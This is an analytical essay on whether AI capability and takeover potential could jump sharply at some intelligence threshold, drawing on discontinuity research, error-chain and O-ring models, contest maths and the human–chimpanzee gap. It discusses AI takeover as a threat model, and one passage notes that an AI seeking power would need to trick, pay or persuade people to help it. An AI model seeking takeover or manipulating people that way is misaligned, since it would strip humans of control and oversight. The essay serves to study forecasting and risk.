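# Is there an intelligence threshold beyond which an AI's capability and power to take over jump?

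## What does the threshold claim say?

The threshold claim is the hypothesis that small improvements in intelligence add little to the abilities and power of an artificial intelligence (AI) until it nears a certain level. Supporters believe that a small improvement around that level would let the AI do much more, possibly including taking power from humans.

The claim matters for planning because AI developers test each new model partly to learn what to expect of the next one. Those tests give adequate warning if ability grows in step with thinking skill. But if there is a threshold, a model that could do no serious harm might be followed by one that is only slightly better at thinking and could do serious harm.

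The threshold claim is that extra cognition adds little to an AI's power below a certain level of intelligence, because the AI cannot yet do the tasks that would make the extra cognition useful, and adds a lot above that level. Similarly, a slightly quicker mind doesn't help someone who cannot read to use a library, but it helps with every book once they learn to read. Few people would dispute that a weak AI can do little or that a very intelligent one could do a lot. The dispute is over whether the benefit of extra cognition rises sharply within a narrow range between the two.

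### Three curves

Discussions of AI "progress" often conflate three quantities. An agent's *cognitive level* is how good it is at thinking in general, treated for now as a position on one scale. Its *capability* is what it can get done, measured by the tasks it succeeds at. *Takeover potential* is the chance that an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed if it tried to take control from humans. Three curves plot cognitive level against time, capability against cognitive level, and takeover potential against capability.

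A *threshold effect* is a large change in an outcome that follows from a small change in an underlying quantity near a particular value. The threshold claim is that the second or third curve has such an effect. The first curve might also jump, for instance if a laboratory found a much better way to train its models, but that would be a sudden gain in intelligence itself, which could happen whether or not a threshold exists.

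The figures below are invented. They describe two worlds in which AI's cognitive level rises at the same steady pace.

| Year | Cognitive level | World A: tasks done, out of 100 | World B: tasks done, out of 100 | World B: takeover potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 30 | 3% |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 4% |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40% |
| 6 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 41% |

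In World A, the step is in the second curve. The move from level 40 to level 50 is no bigger than earlier moves, but it adds fifty tasks, while each earlier move added two. In World B, the number of tasks rises steadily with cognitive level, and the step is in the third curve. People in World B who tested their models every year would see nothing unusual in year 5.

Takeover potential (P) depends on capability (C), which depends on cognitive level (L), which changes over time (t). Where these curves are smooth, takeover potential grows at the rate dP/dt = (dP/dC) × (dC/dL) × (dL/dt). A constant dL/dt does not limit the other two slopes.

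Real measurements seldom isolate one curve. The best-known, from the testing organisation METR, tracks the length of task AI models can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, grant this in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. But they say that a quantity can rise smoothly and still have drastic results. METR's curve plots capability against time, so it combines the first two relations. Its smoothness is some evidence against a large step in the second curve over the range models have covered so far, but it has little bearing on the third curve or on levels no model has reached.

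Steps like this also occur outside AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aircraft came to hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes gradually got faster and flew further for sixteen years, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they had enough range to cross. They reached that range in 1919, and the record speed rose about fourfold in one flight.

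### What counts as a jump

A threshold effect need not produce a sudden event. If AI took thirty years to move through the critical band, capability could rise gradually from year to year even if the second curve were very steep. Suddenness therefore needs a separate measure, and the usual one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area) defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it delivers at once.

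AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity by dividing the gain since the last data point by the previous yearly rate, then subtracting the years that passed. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything above ten years as worth recording and anything above a hundred as large. World A's step is a discontinuity of 24 years (fifty tasks at two a year, less the one year that passed), while its cognitive level shows no discontinuity. For comparison, AI Impacts finds a jump of a little over five years in the strength of chess programs in 2007.

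The measure needs a past trend, and it fails for anything that starts at zero, because the first increase then equals infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every new product creates one. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. The upper rows of the table use 1% to 4% for convenience. If AI's true takeover potential has so far been zero, the measure can't give a meaningful size in years for the first rise in that potential, however important it is.

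A true jump also differs from a steep climb. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where any point is barely higher than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. In the model he discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that. This could happen without any single advance breaking the trend, but it would still be too fast for a parliament that takes four years to pass a law.

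Finally, a trend can change its growth rate, so that the line bends upwards without a break and the new pace persists. An intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines that design ever better machines, would be a change of this kind, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before. Grace found, on a quick count, that 15 of 38 technological trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, further fast progress is more likely after a jump. Jumps and changes in growth rate can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight. In the land speed record, the rate of progress changed so abruptly, and new records came so close together, that whether the data contain any jumps depends on how soon one treats a new pace as the trend.

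### Can minds go on one scale?

All this assumes that "cognitive level" means something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single number can capture it. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They see no principled way to weight those goals and environments, so similarly plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. The problem is worse for AI than for people because AI has what they call *strange intelligence*, meaning that it is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes produces both brilliant answers and blunders that few humans would make. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but that does not make them as capable in general.

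Even within one skill, intuitions about distance can mislead. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) criticizes a popular scale of intelligence that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points further up. Chess has a proper rating system, and its ratings don't fit this picture. A beginner rates around 300 and the best human ever 2882, while estimates put the best possible play at around 3600. The human range is therefore more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and perfect play. Chess is one narrow game with an unusually low ceiling, as Vinding partly concedes, so the numbers do not carry over to science or politics, but they do show that the spacing on the popular scale is arbitrary.

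The threshold claim depends on how cognitive levels are spaced. If level 50 in the table is relabeled as level 500, World A's cliff becomes a slope, though what each AI can do hasn't changed. The claim that capability jumps with cognitive level therefore has no definite meaning until level is measured in units of its own. Those units could be brain size, the computing power used to train a model, or years of research effort, and each could give a different answer about whether there is a jump.

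The threshold claim can survive the objection that intelligence is not a single scale if it relies only on a rough ordering of AIs. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, and add that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But they point out that humans far outclass chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans without anyone being able to put a number on it. Developers build a series of models, and the later ones do better at most things people want from them. These models can be roughly ordered even if all possible minds cannot, and one can ask whether a small step in that order brings a large change in what the models can do. The objection does rule out a single critical score, because two AIs with the same average could be on opposite sides of a threshold if one lacks a skill that the other has.

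### Turing and von Neumann

The comparison of minds with chain reactions goes back to the paper that introduced the Turing test. Near its end, Turing (1950) returns to an objection from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine produces a response and then dies away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes. Turing also compares the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor). If the pile is below the critical size, the disturbance the neutron causes fades, but in a big enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile.

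Turing suggests that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seem "very definitely subcritical", and Turing asks whether someone could make a supercritical machine. His threshold falls within the human range and concerns how ideas multiply. He does not connect it with power. He calls the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and does not present it as evidence.

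John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first modern computers, had reached a similar idea while working on a different problem, machines that build machines. His 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* ends by suggesting that machines below a certain minimum level of complexity can only produce machines less complicated than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities". He developed the idea in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

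The Illinois lectures start from two intuitions that contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and any machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, so complication should decline with each generation. Yet living things reproduce, and over the ages their descendants have become far more elaborate. Von Neumann resolves this with a design that has three components: one builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes, one copies instructions, and one controls the other two. If the instructions describe the whole assembly, it builds a duplicate of itself and supplies the duplicate with a copy of the instructions. If the instructions also describe another device, the assembly builds that too. A chance change in this added part of the instructions passes to the offspring without stopping reproduction.

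From this he concluded that there is a "critical size" below which construction is degenerative and above which, if properly arranged, it "can become explosive". He guessed that this size was in the millions of simple parts. By "complication" he meant how difficult and involved the things are that an object can do, which is close to capability. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to define or measure it.

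Unlike Turing's image, the design supports the possibility of such a threshold in a setting with exact rules, but the threshold is not one for thought. Lecture notes from Binghamton University (2024) stress that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for open-ended evolution by natural selection, and that he considered self-copying alone trivial because crystals do it. Neither he nor Turing argued that an AI slightly better at thinking would suddenly be able to do far more in the world, so that claim needs separate evidence.

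### Where people disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will probably cross critical thresholds. They do not claim to know where the thresholds are, and they think nobody knows. They suggest that the missing element might be long-term memory, the ability to build smarter AIs, or something no one has listed.

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, expects no threshold that matters. He argues that a cruder version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the finished version and would have almost as large an effect, so it should transform the world before the better one appears. AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's historical study, reviewed the arguments for a large jump around AGI and found none convincing, but considered the question open. In that review, the group judged large jumps in technology to be very rare. Grace later reported that they were more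 common than she had thought, though still not that common.

Others believe there is a threshold but think humans have already crossed it. The physicist David Deutsch, in passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, holds that humans can understand anything that anyone can understand. A greater mind could have more speed and memory, but people can make up for those with computers or pencil and paper. Deutsch expects AI to arrive "in a jump to universality", so on his view machines still have a threshold to cross. That threshold leads to the human level, and there is none above it. Vinding reaches a similar conclusion by looking at culture, arguing that going from no symbolic language and no accumulating technology to having both is a step from zero to one, which no species or machine can take a second time.

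The jump might also come from competition, with no level of intelligence being special in itself. In a world that humans run, an AI might gain a great deal when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better, much as in World B. AI Impacts considers this argument as it applies to economic value and finds it weak, because people differ widely in skill and a machine would overtake them on some tasks long before others.

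## How can steady gains in cognition produce a sudden gain in ability?

World A has a step because its figures include one, but in a real AI something would have to cause it. People who expect a step have pointed to long tasks that a single error ruins, systems that lack only one component, goals that bring no benefit until they are fully achieved, and contests in which a small advantage decides the result. At least in theory, each of these can turn smooth improvement into a sharp rise.

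### Long chains of steps

Many tasks consist of steps that must all go right. If an AI succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. It completes a task half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives the length of that task, n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
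|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

An increase in accuracy from 95% to 99.9% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from less than 1% to about 90%. When accuracy is high, the half-success length (the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50%) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that AI progress can therefore look slower than it is. If accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, each gain is smaller than the last, but the half-success length doubles each time, from 1 step to 16.

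Success rises steeply, but not all at once. On a 100-step task, it goes from 10% to 90% as the error rate per step falls from about 2.3% to 0.1%, or between four and five halvings. If errors halved every seven months, that would take about two and a half years. Tasks also vary in length, so an AI would master 50-step tasks before 100-step ones, and its total ability would grow more smoothly than its success at any one length.

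Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, to test whether length alone causes failure. They gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models lasted longer, even though extra knowledge was of no use in the task.

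Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so p was not constant. Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. The researchers also tested whether earlier errors contributed. The more of a model's earlier answers they replaced with wrong ones, the more errors it made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

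The researchers then asked each model to add up many words in a single turn and recorded how many it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, it would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% respectively, and these differences would be hard to detect with an ordinary test of single steps. The task is artificial, though, and gives no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake.

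Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Nobody knows how many steps such tasks have, so Ord measured their length by the time a person needs to do them. If an AI has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%. This constant failure rate implies that the tasks an AI can do with 80% reliability are about a third as long as those it can do with 50% reliability, and that those it can do with 99% reliability are about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

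People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate for AI as well, because a new analysis showed that success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would imply. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for how long a task AI can do with 99% reliability.

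*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length can't establish whether AIs become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It would complete 39% of 30-minute tasks and 27% of 60-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 15% of the 60-minute tasks (39% squared), so the failure rate seems to fall with time even though it never changes within a task. Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

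The formula's bigger omission is error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The system completed the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Separate calls to the model voted on each move, and the system accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those tended to come from confused reasoning.

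Suppose an AI chooses between a right move and a single wrong one, and each vote favors the right move with probability p. If it keeps voting until one move leads by k votes, it picks the right one with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99, an AI that does not vote has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 36%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need just a few more votes per step than moderately long ones.

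Correction removes the need for nearly perfect steps, but it creates a new threshold at p = 0.5. If an answer needs a ten-vote lead to win, an AI that is right 60% of the time picks the right move 98% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time picks it 2% of the time. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting fails when all the copies make the same mistake, and it depends on someone splitting the task into small steps. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on whole answers. The prompt in the Hanoi experiment supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a weak model can carry out a very long plan but doesn't show that it can devise one.

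### The missing piece

According to the missing-piece argument, a system may gain most of its ability at once when nearly all of it already works and one small component, which was absent or very poor, is added or improved.

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 supplies the arithmetic. The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, output is the product of the quality of every component:

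Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here each q lies between 0 and 1, and B is a constant that we can set to 1. Suppose a system has ten components, nine with a quality of 0.95 and one with 0.05. Their average is 0.86, but their product is only 0.03. Raising the weak component to 0.95 lifts the average to 0.95 and multiplies the product by 19, to 0.60. If the other nine had a quality of 0.5, the same improvement would add less than 0.002 to the product. A developer might therefore add a component to an early system and see almost no benefit, then add the same component to a later system and see a large one.

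The last piece can be something simple. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a wiki about AI, distinguishes this argument from the belief that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that researchers have yet to find. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can cut its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who grow up without the thinking skills that other people would have taught them. In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He said it broke the trend in how well programs played Go, although it added little to earlier AI technology.

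The argument is weaker if the missing component improves gradually. In the O-ring formula, output is proportional to the quality of the weak component, so if that quality rises from 0.05 to 0.95 over ten years, output rises over the same ten years. Output jumps only if the component arrives nearly complete. Most components have crude early versions, and even a crude version helps a lot when everything else is good. For instance, an AI without long-term memory can keep notes in a file. Developers also have a strong reason to work on whatever is holding a system back. The argument is most convincing for a component that either works or doesn't, or for one that nobody has recognised as missing.

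Economists who study automation have found a related kind of jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can give an AI several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. As a simple case, suppose a job has three steps that each take a person an hour, checking the AI's work also takes an hour, and the AI starts again whenever the check finds a fault. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability q, the firm needs 1/q³ checks on average. When q is below 0.69, the checks take more than three hours on average, so it's faster for a person to do the whole job. Above 0.69, giving the AI all three steps saves time, so a tiny improvement in q can take the AI from doing none of the steps to doing all three.

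But at q = 0.69 the two arrangements cost the same. The firm's costs fall gradually from there, so its gains don't jump even though the work changes hands suddenly. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) likewise finds that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the quality of automation improves smoothly.

### Payoff thresholds

An AI that improves steadily can still gain an ability suddenly if the task has a payoff threshold, which is a level of performance below which improvement is worth little and at which it becomes worth a great deal. In an example from AI Impacts, boats improve continuously, but a boat that can sail only 90% of the way to the next island is no use for getting there.

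AI Impacts replies that people would see the benefit and spend money to get it. Suppose guns now shoot at 100 metres a second, and a gun would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500 metres a second than at just under. Manufacturers would then put effort into making a gun that fast until it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. The higher price would offset most of the gain in usefulness, so the speed of guns would jump but their value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts admits this is a theoretical argument. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which brought a leap in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness.

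The gun makers in this story know that the critical speed is 500 metres a second. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether AI Impacts has assumed that people can locate a threshold in advance, and AI Impacts' argument depends mostly on that assumption. If the critical speed could equally well be anywhere between 100 and 1,000 metres a second, an improvement of 10 metres a second has a one-in-ninety chance of crossing it. That chance is worth paying for, but nobody has a reason to pay for a leap to 500 in particular, so makers would pay for one small improvement after another. The improvement that crossed the threshold would cost about as much as the one before it and be worth a hundred times more. Over the whole search, the makers might still spend as much as crossing the threshold was worth, but the buyer of the gun that crossed it would see a sudden jump in value.

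AI resembles the second case more than the first. Developers mostly try to raise general ability, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect critical thresholds, do not know where those thresholds are. The reply also applies only to abilities that customers will pay for. AI Impacts lists the ability to take over the world, alongside economic value, as something that might jump while the underlying technology improves smoothly. Companies compete to sell useful AI, not AI that can overthrow them, so market spending gives no reason to expect a smooth rise in that ability.

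AI Impacts also objects that payoff thresholds could be common without AI being especially likely to meet a large one. AI might be special in this way because it competes with people.

### Contests

In a contest, the threshold is the opponent's level. The Elo system, which chess uses for its ratings, shows how sharp it can be. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

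E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 35 Elo points has an expected score of 55% in each game. Ignoring draws, that player has about an 84% chance of winning a match of 101 games, because they win 55 or 56 on average and need only 51. A player who is 35 points behind has a 16% chance. In a match of 1,001 games, the stronger player's chance rises to 99.9%. A small advantage matters more in a longer match, provided the games are independent and the weaker side does not learn from its losses.

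The human-competition threshold applies this idea to AI. It is the point at which AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, which would make the change more gradual. In chess, for example, if a program gained 50 rating points a year, it would take less than a year and a half to go from a 45% to a 55% chance against any given player, but more than fifty years to climb from a beginner's rating to the human record. Even against one worker, AI Impacts sees no threshold unless an employer must hire either the worker or the machine for the whole job.

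That is a good reply for a labour market, where a machine competes with many people separately. It is weaker when people act together, as in an army or a government, because an AI would then face a single opponent, and differences among individuals would not spread the threshold out. AI Impacts says it would also reconsider if the human range proved very narrow in some ability that matters everywhere.

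### The distribution of task difficulty

A simple model covers all of these mechanisms. Let a task's difficulty be the lowest cognitive level at which an AI can do it, and let F(c) be the share of tasks that an AI at level c can do, which are those of difficulty c or less. A small gain in level adds only the tasks with difficulty just above c, so capability jumps only if there are many such tasks.

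Suppose task difficulties follow a bell curve centred on level 50. If the standard deviation is 20 levels, an AI that improves from level 45 to level 55 becomes able to do about another 20% of all tasks. If the standard deviation is 2 levels, the same improvement adds 99%.

Long chains of steps do little by themselves to make many tasks become possible at about the same time, because real tasks last anywhere from seconds to years. A missing piece can have that effect, since every task that requires it becomes possible when it arrives. So can a common opponent, because an AI that can beat that opponent in one contest may be close to beating it in others. To account for payoff thresholds, we have to weight tasks by their value. A single task can then produce a jump if it is worth more than all the others combined.

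Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built an economic model on this idea. At any time, machines can do all tasks up to a certain complexity, and that limit rises as technology improves. Their preferred measure of complexity is the computing power a task requires. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the results for different distributions of task complexity. In one scenario, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of ever harder tasks, so the share left to people shrinks at a constant rate but never reaches zero. In others, complexity has an upper limit, on the grounds that the human brain's computing power is finite. Machines then take over every task within 20 years, or within 5 if the tail is shorter. These distributions are assumptions, so the model shows how strongly the outcome depends on the shape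 of F but provides no evidence about the actual shape.

Individual firms can also have thresholds that don't show up in economy-wide data. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, each firm reorganises abruptly when AI reaches a certain quality. But because firms differ in how they use AI, the economy as a whole can follow one of economists' standard smooth production curves. Smooth national statistics are therefore weak evidence that no single firm or AI project has crossed a threshold.

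### Do people fill the gaps?

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued to Yudkowsky that we shouldn't expect many thresholds in AI's impact, because humans will do whatever AI can't. If science consists of 100 kinds of task and AI can do 5 of them, people will do the other 95. Later, AI may do 15 and people 85. AI therefore becomes useful long before it can do every task, and its effects grow gradually.

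This can work even when one poor component spoils the product. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker whose machine takes over one task can spend more time on the others. Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the two qualities are multiplied to give the result. A worker who splits the day evenly achieves 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and achieve 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the machine is worth using even though it does its task worse than the worker did.

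When people do the tasks AI can't, they smooth the early part of the rise more than the end. Suppose all tasks take people equally long and AI does its share instantly, so the total time depends only on the tasks left to people. The work goes twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Even if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate, most of the speed-up comes from the last few. Once AI can do everything, the only limit is its own speed. The effect would be larger in AI research, where faster work also produces better AI.

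People also cannot easily fill every gap in an AI's abilities. AI Impacts notes that if computers are fast but cannot drive safely, a human driver has no way to use their speed. The first car safe enough to drive itself might therefore be much better than people in some respects, such as noticing bicycles. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI prepare research, slides and examples in one block and then check the result, whereas a tutor prepares while talking with the student, so each handover to AI interrupts the work. They suggest that AI may enter tutoring only once it can do the whole job.

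Yudkowsky accepts that people will combine their work with AI's but expects the results to be modest. He thinks weaker AI will support industries in which people do most of the work and AI does one part, and that the owners will take the profit and attempt nothing more ambitious. Human institutions can also cause delays. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little if officials still take months to approve it. On this view, AI's effect stays small until AI can get around such obstacles, and then grows quickly. Ngo's argument holds only if people are available and fast enough to keep up.

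Ngo's argument also assumes that people are willing to fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. People will gladly do this for medical research, but few would knowingly help an AI take power from them. An AI that tried to take over would have to do every necessary part itself, or get people to do the rest by tricking, paying or persuading them. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect gradual growth in AI's economic effects than in its ability to take over.

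## Does the gap between humans and other apes show a threshold?

People who expect AI to cross a threshold often argue that evolution has already crossed one. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, which is not long by the standards of evolution. Humans have since been to the Moon, while chimpanzees survive where humans let them. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence of at least one threshold effect in intelligence. Their argument has four steps:

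1. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, but it has the same main parts, and no extra module for engineering.
2. It got there gradually, as our ancestors' brains became slightly bigger and slightly better.
3. The difference in what the two species can do is enormous.
4. So a small improvement somewhere along the way must have made a very large difference, and the same could happen with AI.

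A three- or fourfold increase in size is small in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings. Few people would say that each tripling opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, so the growth would have to come at the right point on the scale to have that effect. The argument also assumes that humans owe their power to the difference in brains, which is harder to establish than it looks.

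### A larger brain of the same kind

The claim about anatomy holds up fairly well. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by breaking the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She reports that it has 86 billion neurons on average, as many as one would expect in any primate brain that size, and that the cerebral cortex makes up about 75% of the brain's mass in humans and 73% in chimpanzees.

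Because the human brain is a primate brain, it has more neurons than a rodent brain of the same weight would, which would have only about 12 billion. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about ten times as large, but a rodent brain would have to be 35 times as large. Elephants have heavier brains than humans, so a scale based on brain weight would rank them above us, but Herculano-Houzel expects that a scale based on the number of neurons would not.

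There is some dispute about whether the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and abstract thought, is disproportionately large in humans. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives its share of the neocortex as nearly 30% in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, figures that go back to the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. But Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that a study directed by Herculano-Houzel found the region has the same relative volume and the same proportion of neurons in humans as in other primates. If Brodmann's figures are right, human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in their proportions as well as their size.

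Herculano-Houzel also estimates neuron numbers for extinct relatives of humans from the size of their skulls.

| Species | Neurons (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Early *Homo* | 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern humans | 86 |

These figures support the claim that brains grew in steps, but they make it hard to explain the jump in power by neuron numbers alone. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as people do now but never farmed or built a town, and *Homo sapiens* didn't either for most of its history. Either the critical number of neurons is too close to the modern number to detect from skulls, or something else caused the jump.

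Human brains may have grown when they did because more food energy became available. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans have added since an orangutan-sized ancestor need another 360 kilocalories a day. Herculano-Houzel doubts that great apes could get that much extra from their diet, and suggests that cooking removed the limit. That would explain a spurt in the growth of cognition, but it wouldn't show how much each extra neuron contributed to cognition.

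### Toddlers against apes

If humans are better at thinking in general, young children should outdo apes at every kind of task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and telling which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the share of correct responses.

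| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks, but about twice as well on social ones. The gap was by far the largest in learning by watching, where participants saw an experimenter solve a problem with no obvious answer and then tried it themselves. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special skills for learning from others, and that these skills appear early and let them acquire most of their other abilities from their culture.

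The chimpanzees matched the children on causality only because of one of the four tasks, a single attempt to fetch a reward with a stick, at which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children succeeded. On the other three, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. Humans also ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage, though earlier studies that used members of the apes' own species had found no significant effect. The children were also still developing, so the experiment can't separate what culture adds after the age of two from what a maturing brain would add without it.

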